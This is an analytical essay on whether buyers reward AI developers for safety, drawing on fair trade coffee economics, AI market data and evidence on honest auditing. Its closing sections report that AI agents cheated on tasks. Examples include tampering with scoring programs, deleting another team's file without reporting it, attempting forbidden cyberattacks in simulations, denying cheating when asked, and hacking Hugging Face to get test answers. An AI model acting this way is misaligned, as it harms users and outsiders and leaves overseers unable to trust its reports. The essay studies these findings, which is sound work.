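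Suppose a cooperative certifies its whole crop but finds fair trade buyers for only a quarter of it. A premium of 20 cents on each pound sold as fair trade is then worth 0.25 × 20 = 5 cents per certified pound. De Janvry and colleagues estimate that certification costs about 3 cents a pound, which leaves a gain of 2 cents, so more cooperatives certify. But demand for fair trade coffee doesn't rise when more farmers certify, so each newcomer reduces the share of their crop that the others can sell as fair trade. Once that share has fallen to 15 percent, the premium is worth 3 cents per certified pound, which only covers the cost of certification.

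A higher premium doesn't solve the problem, because it attracts more cooperatives until the gain has gone again.

| Premium per pound sold as fair trade | Share of certified crop sold as fair trade | Premium per certified pound | Left after certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20¢ | 100% | 20¢ | 17¢ |
| 20¢ | 25% | 5¢ | 2¢ |
| 20¢ | 15% | 3¢ | 0¢ |
| 60¢ | 25% | 15¢ | 12¢ |
| 60¢ | 5% | 3¢ | 0¢ |

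Shoppers pay extra, buyers pay the full fair trade price and inspectors certify only farmers who qualify, so nobody is cheating. But the money goes on certifying coffee that the cooperatives then sell as ordinary coffee. De Janvry and colleagues add that certifiers in the producing countries earn a fee for each certification, so they have no reason to limit the number.

To test this, they used the records of a large association of Central American coffee cooperatives from 1997 to 2009. The association sometimes split a delivery of beans and sold part as fair trade and part as ordinary coffee. This let the researchers compare the two prices for the same beans, so any difference couldn't be due to fair trade farmers growing better coffee.

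In the coffee crisis of 2001 to 2003, the fair trade price was about 60 cents a pound above the market price of 61 cents. The cooperatives gained only about 10 cents per certified pound, because they could sell so little of their crop at the higher price. They sold as little as 13 percent of it as fair trade when the premium was high, and the share recovered to 27 percent in 2008–09, when the premium was low. Their net gain averaged 2.4 cents a pound over the 13 years, and from 2005 to 2009 they lost 1.3 cents a pound. The average gain would have been worth about $50 a year to the median coffee household in Guatemalan producer organisations if growers received all of it, or about $19 if they received only their usual share of the coffee price.

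Cooperatives stayed certified through the bad years because the certificate works like insurance. They paid a small sum each year for the chance to sell part of their crop at a guaranteed minimum price, which is worth little while market prices are high but a lot if they collapse.

Frontier AI has few possible entrants, so newly certified developers are unlikely to compete away a premium for safety. But a safety-focused developer does share a cooperative's problem of recovering all its added costs from only some of its buyers. A cooperative pays to certify every pound but earns extra only on the pounds sold to people who will pay more for the label. Similarly, when a developer delays a training run, the customers willing to pay more for safety have to cover the full cost of the delay.

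### What happened in Costa Rica

Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2022), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They followed all 329 coffee mills in Costa Rica from 1999 to 2014 and looked at how certified mills fared when the world price was below the guaranteed minimum, as it was in nine of the sixteen years.

In those years certification raised the mills' export prices by about 7.5 cents a pound more than in other years. Certified mills also took in 34 percent more coffee from farmers than uncertified ones, sold more, had higher revenues and were less likely to close. Most of the extra coffee probably came from members who would otherwise have sold to a competing mill nearby.

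The disagreement with de Janvry and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Costa Rican exporters gained only 0.11 cents for every cent by which the fair trade price exceeded the market price, which suggests that certified mills sold about 11 percent of their eligible coffee as fair trade. That share is, if anything, lower than the Central American association's. Errors in the data may mean the true share was higher, but over-certification clearly happened in Costa Rica too.

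The researchers differed mainly in what they counted. Dragusanu and colleagues found favourable price effects in years when the minimum price was binding, but no significant effect in other years. Their mill prices also leave out the cost of certification, whereas de Janvry and colleagues averaged over good and bad years and, from 2004 on, subtracted that cost.

In a rough calculation where 11 percent of the crop sells as fair trade, a 60-cent gap between the fair trade and market prices is worth 6.6 cents per certified pound, or 3.6 cents after paying 3 cents for certification. When the market is high and cooperatives get only a 10-cent premium, they lose 1.9 cents per pound. Over nine years of low prices and seven of high prices, the average gain would be about 1.2 cents. The gap was below 60 cents in many of the low-price years, so the true average may have been close to zero, which is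 roughly what de Janvry and colleagues found.

A few cents can still keep a mill open in a year when coffee prices collapse, and they are worth more to a farming household then than when coffee is selling well. Similarly, an ethical premium that hardly changes a firm's average profit could help it through a bad year.

In the Costa Rica interviews, cooperatives typically described fair trade as something producers resorted to when they had trouble selling their coffee otherwise. If AI developers behaved similarly, the ones most eager to sell safety would be those that had already fallen behind on capability.

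### Winners and losers

Even where fair trade helps farm owners, it doesn't help everyone who grows coffee. In Costa Rica, a rise in certification from zero to its average level was associated with a 2.2 percent increase in farm owners' incomes. Unskilled workers, the poorest group in the coffee sector and 61 percent of its people, had no measurable gain. The middlemen who transport, store and sell coffee lost 2.6 percent. Inequality between middlemen and farm owners fell, because middlemen earn about 40 percent more. WJCT's *Fair Trade Helps Farmers, But Not Their Hired Workers* describes research by the economist Eva Meemken that reached the same result for hired workers.

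Producers outside the scheme may do worse still. *'Made in Dignity'* (Baland, Duprez and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the University of Namur, presents a theoretical model of trade between rich consumers and poor producers. Some of the traders who buy from the producers get a fair trade label and must pay them more. The model's assumptions should favour the label, because inspection is perfect and consumers enjoy buying fairly.

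The label still always leaves some people worse off. As long as some consumers keep buying the unlabelled good, consumers must find the two goods equally attractive at current prices. They can therefore gain only if the unlabelled good gets cheaper, which means lower pay for the people who make it. Some labelled producers also lose, because they have switched from a trader who suited them better to one who pays slightly more. The label's effects are weaker where traders have more power over producers, which is also where one would most want it to work.

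This result comes from a model, not a measurement, and the model assumes that consumers care only about their own purchases. Baland and colleagues acknowledge that the result could change if consumers also cared about what happened to producers without a label. They do cite some matching evidence from Bangladesh, where conditions improved in factories that met ethical standards while workers in other factories ended up worse off.

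The fall in the unlabelled price is worrying for AI safety. If conscientious customers leave a careless developer, it has spare computing power and can offer lower prices to everyone else. Those lower prices might win back some of the lost sales, so the public would gain less than the departing customers hoped.

### How large the niche gets, and how long it lasts

Niche markets for ethical products can grow for a long time. According to Dragusanu, Giovannucci and Nunn, sales of fair trade coffee rose from 12,000 tonnes in 2000 to 123,200 tonnes in 2011, or about 24 percent a year. American sales of organic products grew by around 20 percent a year between 1990 and 2002.

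Fair trade sales started from a very small base. Americans spent about $1.4 billion on fair trade goods in 2011, less than $5 a person. The label did much better at the expensive end of the market. Hainmueller and colleagues put its share of speciality coffee in the United States at close to 20 percent, compared with about 3 percent of all retail coffee.

More recent figures mostly count producers. The number of farmers and workers in the Fairtrade system rose from 1.6 million in 2016 to more than 2 million in 2021. This is weak evidence of demand because, with over-certification, the number of producers can grow without a rise in sales. Baland and colleagues put the total premium paid to producers in 2021 at about 200 million euros, or less than 100 euros for each farmer or worker.

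Organic food is in one respect a better comparison for AI developers than fair trade, because organic certification requires farmers to change how they grow the crop, which often reduces the harvest. Fair trade mainly aims to raise what farmers earn. Organic coffee is therefore scarcer. The Central American association sold all of its organic coffee under the fair trade label but had to sell most of its other certified coffee on the ordinary market.

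During the 2000–01 price crash, growers in Nicaragua got 41 cents a pound for conventional coffee sold through a cooperative, 63 cents for organic and 84 cents for fair trade. But certified farmers had to sell some of their harvest as ordinary coffee, so they averaged 56 cents a pound overall, against 40 for conventional farmers. When a standard is expensive to meet, newcomers are less able to compete away the premium, but producers spend most of it on meeting the standard. Careful AI development looks more like such a standard than like fair trade, because the precautions change how the developer works and cost it money.

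How long customers keep paying extra for ethical products probably depends on how well off they are. *Income Shocks and Demand for Sustainable Products* (2025) uses a panel of American households from 2004 to 2019, in which richer households spent more on organic food. Richer households may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that income is the cause. But Bartling, Valero and Weber changed buyers' incomes in a laboratory market and found that higher incomes raised the share of responsible purchases. This supports Shleifer's hope that richer societies will pay more for ethical behavior, but it also means that some customers may give up a cautious developer's product when their income falls.

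The experiments provide little evidence of durability because the grocery stores kept the higher price for only a few weeks and a laboratory market lasts about an hour and a half. Fair trade, which has kept going since 1988, and certified organic food, which has been on sale in America since 1990, are better evidence.

Both have lasted, but with a minority of buyers, mainly people who were already paying for something better than the cheapest option. A careful AI developer could probably find similar customers if its product were as good as its rivals' and its precautions added less than about a tenth to the price. Nothing in the coffee evidence suggests that there would be enough of them to cover a large part of the cost of training frontier models.

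## Who pays for safety in AI models

By several measures, Anthropic sold more AI to businesses than OpenAI did in late 2026, and it emphasizes its caution the most. If customers chose it for that caution, a careful developer can hope for a much larger market share than fair trade coffee, which won about 3 percent of American retail coffee sales. But Anthropic's customers may have wanted the model that was best at writing software, just as most coffee buyers in the New England stores probably chose by taste.

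### How far ahead Anthropic is

Businesses that build a model into their own software pay for access through an API, which connects the software to the model. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of this spending at 55 percent, up from 40 percent a year earlier. OpenAI's share rose from 27 to 31 percent, and Google's fell from 21 to 9 percent. Menlo is a venture capital firm with a stake in Anthropic, so it gains if people believe Anthropic is winning.

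Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) found OpenAI ahead in a survey of executives at 100 very large companies. They reported the survey in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has a stake in OpenAI. OpenAI received about 56 percent of these companies' spending on models. Seventy-eight percent of the companies used OpenAI's models in production, while 44 percent used Anthropic's. About a month earlier, Menlo had put OpenAI's share of API spending at 27 percent.

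The two investors surveyed different customers. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups, including makers of AI coding tools, and Anthropic is strongest in coding. Many large companies had also adopted OpenAI's models early and kept them because they worked well enough.

Payment records are better evidence than either survey because they show what companies did rather than what an executive remembered. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, which supplies company cards and expense software to American businesses, to see which AI developers those businesses pay. In October 2026, 44.8 percent paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of American businesses, however.

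Many of the businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic was paid by 44.8 percent of them and OpenAI by 40.6 percent, which adds up to 85.4 percent, but only 56.8 percent paid for any AI at all. At least 28.6 percent must therefore have paid both. That is at least about 64 percent of Anthropic's customers, so most of them can't have been refusing on principle to deal with a less careful developer.

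Anthropic is also ahead of OpenAI on revenue. It took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026).

However, these two figures aren't comparable. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains that Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of these sales. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for a model and the cloud company keeps $30, Anthropic would report $100 of revenue, but OpenAI might report $70.

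Accounting differences could explain the whole $7 billion gap only if OpenAI's partners kept $7 billion of what customers paid for its models, on top of the $10 billion that OpenAI counted. That seems like a lot, so Anthropic probably sold more under either accounting method, though by less than $7 billion.

### Why businesses switch models

Menlo has asked businesses several times why they change models. In 2024, 46 percent named security and safety, 44 percent price, 42 percent performance and 41 percent expanded capabilities, according to a passage from Menlo's report that Willison (2024) quotes. Security and safety led by only two percentage points, and performance and expanded capabilities both amount to wanting a better model. Because respondents could give more than one reason, anywhere from 42 to 83 percent may have given at least one of those two.

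A year later, safety was well behind performance and price. Menlo's figures for mid-2025, as reported in heise's *Changing of the guard*, were 61 percent for performance, 36 percent for price and 22 percent for security and compliance. The wording had changed, so the fall from 46 to 22 percent may not mean that businesses cared less. "Compliance" usually means obeying laws and contracts, so some people who would have chosen "safety" might not have chosen "security and compliance".

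Neither wording separates public safety from customer safety. A bank that gives security as a reason is probably thinking of its own accounts and its customers' data, so even the 46 percent is mostly evidence of demand for customer safety.

Menlo concluded in 2026 that "money follows capability", at least for now. The timing of Anthropic's rise supports this. Anthropic set out its views on safety in 2023, when its share of the business market was 12 percent. Its share doubled in 2024, after it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some businesses left OpenAI's GPT-4 for what was then the best model available. Anthropic's case for caution was already public by then, so it can't easily explain why customers came when they did.

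Menlo's stake in Anthropic doesn't obviously bias this finding, because an investor would be just as pleased to report that customers pay for safety. Wang and colleagues at a16z, which has invested in a rival, came to a similar view. They found that Anthropic led in software development and data analysis, where technology chiefs consistently attributed their adoption of AI to rapid gains in capability. Three-quarters of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, its most advanced models, while 46 percent of OpenAI's customers were using GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.2 Pro. Customers who mainly wanted to support a careful company could have bought an older, cheaper Claude model.

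Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 as rivals caught up. Its revenue grew 47 percent, down from 144 percent the quarter before. Percentage growth normally slows as a company gets bigger, but Anthropic also added less revenue in dollars, about $5.4 billion after nearly $7 billion. Mowshowitz blames a period when its models compared less well with rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, OpenAI's Astra model impressed people, and Anthropic's Fable model had problems over data retention.

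OpenAI grew by nearly 50 percent in the same quarter, which The Straits Times attributes to new models, "aggressive price cuts" and more attention to agents. If businesses had been buying from Anthropic mainly for its caution, a better and cheaper model from OpenAI should have mattered less. Still, Anthropic grew by 47 percent in those three months, and it's impossible to say how much more its growth would have slowed with a worse reputation.

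### Customers who say they chose safety

VentureBeat argues that businesses prefer Claude because Anthropic's greater attention to safety makes it more predictable than its rivals. Some customers have made similar points. Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company, gave Claude to 2,500 of its developers. Gunjan Patel, a director of engineering there, said Anthropic gave safety and security much higher priority than other AI developers did and discussed security in every meeting. GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, found that Claude stood out for avoiding "distracting, unsafe, or deceptive behaviors".

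Palo Alto Networks and GitLab both use "safety" to mean safety for the customer. Palo Alto Networks sells cybersecurity and would soon be in trouble if its own code had vulnerabilities, so it has good reason to want a supplier that worries about security. GitLab wants a coding assistant that does what the programmer asked and reports honestly on what it has done. VentureBeat concedes that GitLab was using the language of safety to describe reliability.

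VentureBeat bases its link between safety work and sales largely on how Anthropic and OpenAI test and document their models. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 runs to 153 pages and shows how often attackers succeeded when they had up to 200 attempts. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 is 60 pages long and covers single attempts. Anthropic's report is more thorough, and a bank's legal department might well prefer it. But VentureBeat doesn't show that the reports won any contracts, and Anthropic's sales fit better with another explanation, that customers choose it for coding. In late 2025 it led OpenAI by 54 percent to 21 in coding, compared with 40 to 27 across all business use.

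Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI dominated customer support. If predictability were Anthropic's main attraction, it should have done especially well there, because an erratic chatbot can publicly embarrass a company. OpenAI arrived first, so this doesn't refute VentureBeat's explanation, but it does suggest that reliability wasn't enough to make many businesses switch.

Safety and capability may not always be separable. An agent that follows its instructions for six hours is safer than one that drifts from them, and it also gets more work done, so a customer who pays for it is paying for both. But rivals can make their agents follow instructions for purely commercial reasons, and they can sell those agents without screening for bioweapons work.

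Some kinds of caution may put businesses off. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### The weekend Claude overtook ChatGPT

That dispute seemed to show that the general public would reward a developer for its principles. On Friday, February 27, 2026, the Trump administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude because of Anthropic's limits on military use, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Claude was the most popular iPhone app by Saturday, and on Monday it led downloads across all phones in the United States. Claude had never beaten ChatGPT before, according to data from the market research firm Sensor Tower in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation*.

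One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's App Store rose by 775 percent that Saturday. By Monday, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". So public anger got a response from the company within days, whatever its effect on revenue.

The size of the boycott is much less certain. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* reports that an Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, but the figure came from the person who ran it. A Reddit post urging people to cancel ChatGPT got 30,000 upvotes. Neither figure measures cancelled subscriptions. By the end of September OpenAI had more than 100 million paying users, according to 金融界, so 30,000 cancellations would have been about 0.03 percent of them. Downloads are weak evidence too, since people can try a free app and keep ChatGPT on the same phone.

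People who left ChatGPT may have done so for different reasons. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI had started showing advertisements in ChatGPT that same month and that Anthropic had mocked it for this in a series of Super Bowl commercials. Some of those calling for a boycott pointed to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group supporting Trump. People could have switched because they disliked advertisements, disliked Trump, feared that the government would read their messages, or wanted to keep AI out of weapons. Only the last of these reasons is clearly a wish to protect other people.

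By June there was little sign of a large shift. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a survey of 1,999 American adults who used AI assistants. Zou works for Profound, a marketing software company. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58 percent of respondents, Google's Gemini for 25 percent and Claude for 7 percent. Even if everyone who mainly used Claude had switched to it since February, they would have made up only 7 percent of the market. Many of them must have already been using Claude or switched for other reasons, because it was the main assistant for a third of coding tasks.

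Some of the people who tried Claude may have kept it as a second assistant. Thirty-four percent of Zou's respondents had used it in the past month, far more than made it their main one. But we can't tell how many started in the spring without an earlier survey that used the same method. According to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*, the forecasting firm Emarketer expected only 5.4 percent of American internet users to use Claude in 2026, against 36.6 percent for ChatGPT, and its analyst Nate Elliott said Claude was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform."

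The publicity doesn't seem to have given Claude an unusually good reputation among people who don't use it, either. Zou asked respondents to rank the assistants they trusted most. Among those who had heard of Claude but didn't use it, 41 percent put it in their top three, compared with equivalent figures of 54 percent for ChatGPT and 60 percent for Gemini. Claude did much better with its own users, 76 percent of whom put it in their top three, and it beat ChatGPT by 59 to 41 among people who ranked both. Zou's survey can't show whether using Claude makes people trust it or whether people who already trust it are the ones who use it.

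### What users would pay for

Zou also ran an experiment on what people want from an assistant. Each participant saw six pairs of imaginary subscription plans and chose one plan or neither from each pair. The plans varied at random in their monthly price and in whether people at the company could read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

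The features varied independently of the price, so Zou could compare the effect of each feature with that of a dollar. Adding a dollar to the price made people about 1 percentage point less likely to choose a plan. Keeping human reviewers out made people 11.6 points more likely to choose a plan, making it worth $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 and avoiding training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, keeping human reviewers out was worth $15.24.

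Respondents didn't have to pay these amounts, which are probably higher than what they would actually spend, as in the coffee surveys. Only 18 percent of respondents had ever paid for a plan with better privacy, and about 60 percent didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Price was the most common main reason for choosing a plan, at 38 percent.

An experiment with real money also found substantial demand for privacy. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (Erlei, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), 610 people did a simulated shopping task in which an AI could improve their choices if they shared personal data. The data might then leak to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would use it to offer them a worse deal. When participants knew the chance of a leak was 30 percent, about half used the AI, and the risk of a leak put them off no more than the risk of a random surcharge that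 cost the same. When they knew only that the chance was between 10 and 50 percent, the threat of a leak made them noticeably less willing to use the AI.

Participants could then bid for a label that revealed whether a new AI system would handle their data safely. The auction gave them no reason to bid more or less than the label was worth to them. On average, they bid more than its financial value. A developer that could prove it kept data safe might therefore be able to charge for the proof, especially if customers otherwise had only a vague idea of the risk.

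In both experiments, the people who paid were the people who benefited. The feature that Zou's participants valued most may even conflict with public safety. They would pay $11.20 a month to stop a developer's staff from reading their conversations, but staff may need to read suspicious conversations to catch someone planning an attack.

There seems to be no comparable experiment on how much people would pay for public safety in an AI model. Researchers could easily run one by adding a fourth feature to Zou's plans, such as an outside inspector's assurance that the model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. For now, the nearest substitute is Bartling and Weber's laboratory market, where buyers ended up covering about half of the extra cost of avoiding harm to a bystander. AI customers would probably pay a smaller share.

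### Cheaper rivals

Developers charge businesses by the token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The average price that Ramp's customers paid per million tokens fell by 21 percent in one month, according to Kharazian. A safety-focused developer therefore has to justify any premium in a market where prices can fall this quickly.

The cheapest competition comes from open models, which anyone can download and run. Menlo Ventures found that these models accounted for 19 percent of business usage but only 4 percent of spending. If both shares describe the same market, closed models had 81 percent of usage and 96 percent of spending, so businesses paid five to six times as much for the same amount of use as they did with open models. The true difference is probably smaller, because a company that runs an open model on its own machines has costs that may not be included in the 4 percent.

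That premium is far larger than fair trade coffee ever earned, and customer safety may account for some of it. Wang and colleagues found that more than a third of large companies preferred closed models. The companies' reasons included data security, a shortage of AI staff and the speed at which closed models improved. But these customers pay extra to OpenAI and Google as well as to Anthropic, so the premium can't be a reward for being the most careful developer.

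Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives coding agent scores and average costs per task for closed models. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 and cost $6.86 a task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58, but cost $12.61 and $15.47. A business that chose either Claude model would pay roughly twice as much per task for about the same score.

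Customers may be paying the extra $5.75 or $8.61 for ordinary reasons other than safety. Google released Neon on November 18. Three weeks earlier, Opus 5.5 led Google's best model by three points on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Companies that built their tools around Claude when it was the best choice won't replace it within two weeks. An average score can also hide differences on the tasks a company cares about, and some programmers prefer the way one agent works.

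If Claude keeps its customers for a year at twice the price of an equally capable rival, they must be staying for some reason other than capability, though that reason could be habit rather than safety.

Anthropic has already cut its prices, which Nolan suggests may be a response to rivals' price cuts. Its price reductions and discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so they reduced it by roughly 3.4 percent.

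SpaceXAI, the company behind the Grok models, is growing quickly without emphasizing caution. The share of Ramp's businesses that paid it rose from 4.1 to 6.3 percent in October. Kharazian attributes the growth to a good coding product and a popular agent, and expects it to put more pressure on prices at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's share also rose that month, by 1.1 points, so SpaceXAI's growth wasn't yet reducing Anthropic's business, at least as measured by the number of customers.

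### Is any of the premium for safety?

Hainmueller and colleagues could measure what a fair trade label was worth because they changed the label but kept the coffee the same. Nobody has run a similar experiment with an AI model. Besides price, Claude differs from Gemini and ChatGPT in coding ability, writing style and the company behind it, so market figures can't show how much customers pay for each of these.

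Market share surveys are too imprecise to rule out a small price premium for safety. If Anthropic's reputation for caution let it charge just 2 percent more than it otherwise could, that would have brought in about $330 million in the third quarter. That much each quarter would pay for a great deal of safety research, but for only a limited delay in training a new model if the delay let a rival take even a few percent of Anthropic's sales.

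Anthropic presumably knows better than outsiders do whether customers pay for safety. Mowshowitz concluded from the company's prospectus that it was playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety. That would be odd if it could show investors that it recovered those costs from customers.

The distribution of AI spending makes a large premium for public safety unlikely. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses account for 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from companies in Ramp's data. Most of these big spenders are venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. The table shows what a 5 percent premium would cost different firms per employee.

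| Firm | AI spending per employee per month | Cost of a 5% premium |
|---|---|---|
| Median firm | $16.32 | $0.82 |
| Top 10 percent of spenders | $801 | $40 |
| Top 1 percent of spenders | $10,200 | $510 |

A typical firm could pay the extra 82 cents without noticing, but typical firms provide very little of the money. A 100-person firm in the top 1 percent would have to pay $612,000 a year, mostly for the benefit of strangers, and a competitor could avoid that cost by using Gemini.

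## How buyers can check a safety claim

A company that agreed to pay an extra $612,000 a year for other people's safety would want some assurance that the developer was providing it. Its staff can't watch the developer train and test its models, so they have to trust somebody who can. How far they should trust an outside checker depends on who chose and pays the checker, how much the checker can see, and what happens to the developer after a bad result.

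Other industries have used outside checkers for decades, and economists have measured how honest they are.

### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. The system was strict on paper. The regulator could disqualify auditors for false reports and close factories that broke pollution limits. No audit firm could work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

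Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied factories that chose and paid their own auditors. The factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably saving money by not taking all the pollution readings.

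Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 factories, picked at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

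Under the old system, 29 percent of audits wrongly reported pollution within the legal limit, often with a figure just below it. The new system made such false reports 80 percent less likely. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once also made fewer false reports under the new one, so their honesty evidently depended on who paid them and whether anyone checked their work.

The factories then polluted less. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, which had the most to fear from a regulator with reliable readings.

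The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the factories in the new system got all of them at once. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeating some of the readings does little good if an auditor can still win customers by being lenient, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the work.

### More inspectors, laxer inspections

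Competition among auditors can make them less honest when the companies they inspect choose which auditor to hire, so a buyer who doubts one auditor may not be able to rely on its competitors to keep it honest.

In New York State, private garages test cars' exhaust emissions. They can't compete freely on price, but they can pass a car that ought to fail, and a grateful driver may bring them thousands of dollars' worth of servicing and repairs. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 tests at 11,423 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, increased leniency by less than the one before. New garages, which had few customers and a poor chance of survival, were the most likely to respond to competition with leniency.

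Bennett and colleagues think differences between cars, such as cleaner cars in areas with many garages, are very unlikely to explain the result. Competition also had a larger effect on cars built before 1996, whose results were easiest to fake. These cars take a tailpipe test, and a dishonest garage can fake a pass by testing a different car.

Credit ratings are closer to AI evaluation, because the people who rely on them aren't the people who pay for them. A borrower pays a rating agency to estimate how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors read the rating for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the business, but Fitch raised its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

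*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch grew faster, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and the ratings became worse at predicting default. With little competition from Fitch, companies that Standard & Poor's rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated as sound. With a lot of competition, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

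Becker and Milbourn suggest that the older agencies had less to lose from a bad reputation once they expected a smaller share of future business. This is the same mechanism as in Klein and Leffler's model, applied to the inspector instead of the manufacturer.

This result is less secure than the one from Gujarat because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random, so Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined it in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*. The evidence from government ratings is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after another agency, DBRS, did.

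A lax rating agency is hard to catch because defaults are rare and may come years after the rating. A lax assessor of AI catastrophe risk would be hard to catch for a similar reason, since a year without a disaster may reflect either a safe model or good luck. An auditor's reading in Gujarat was easier to check because a college could repeat it within a fortnight.

### Certificates and report cards

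The best-known certificate for an AI company is for meeting ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Anthropic obtained one in January 2025. The company being certified chooses and pays the certification firm, as the factories in Gujarat did before the reform. The certificate covers the company's procedures for identifying and handling risks, which may reasonably interest a business customer, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

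For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute recruits a panel of experts to grade AI developers, mainly on published documents and answers to a questionnaire. In July 2025 the panel gave Anthropic the best overall grade of seven developers, a C+. The institute is a campaign group and has little reason to flatter the companies. But its graders see mostly what the companies have chosen to write down, and a model can behave quite differently from what its developer intended.

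### What the cheating test found

On December 1, 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publishes the results of 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan runs them on new models as they come out and keeps the questions private to keep them out of developers' training data. Developers don't choose the tester and can't withhold bad results. But Gray Swan is a business, and a careful buyer would ask whether any of the developers it ranks are also its customers.

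One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

Gray Swan tested each model on 25 such scenarios several times. The figures below come from its tracker and, for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

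| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Anthropic has the stronger reputation for caution, but its best models cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. I wouldn't make too much of that gap, because a single scenario could account for nearly all of it. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4 percent. One scenario can't explain Grok's score of 50.9 percent, which requires cheating in at least 13 of the 25.

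Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a wider gap than the one between Anthropic and SpaceXAI. Akerlof listed brand names among the remedies for quality that buyers can't see, but here buyers can tell little from the developer's name about how a particular model will behave. A business that trusted Google because of Neon and then switched to Flash to save money would find that Flash behaves very differently.

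The ranking also depends on the test. In September, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, attempted forbidden cyberattacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's older models did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). In July, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the institute had caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them didn't admit it when asked.

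### What the tests leave out

An agent that cheats mainly hurts the customer who gave it the job, but it can also hurt outsiders. For example, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. A low cheating rate is therefore some comfort to the public, but it doesn't measure whether a developer stops people from using an obedient model to make weapons.

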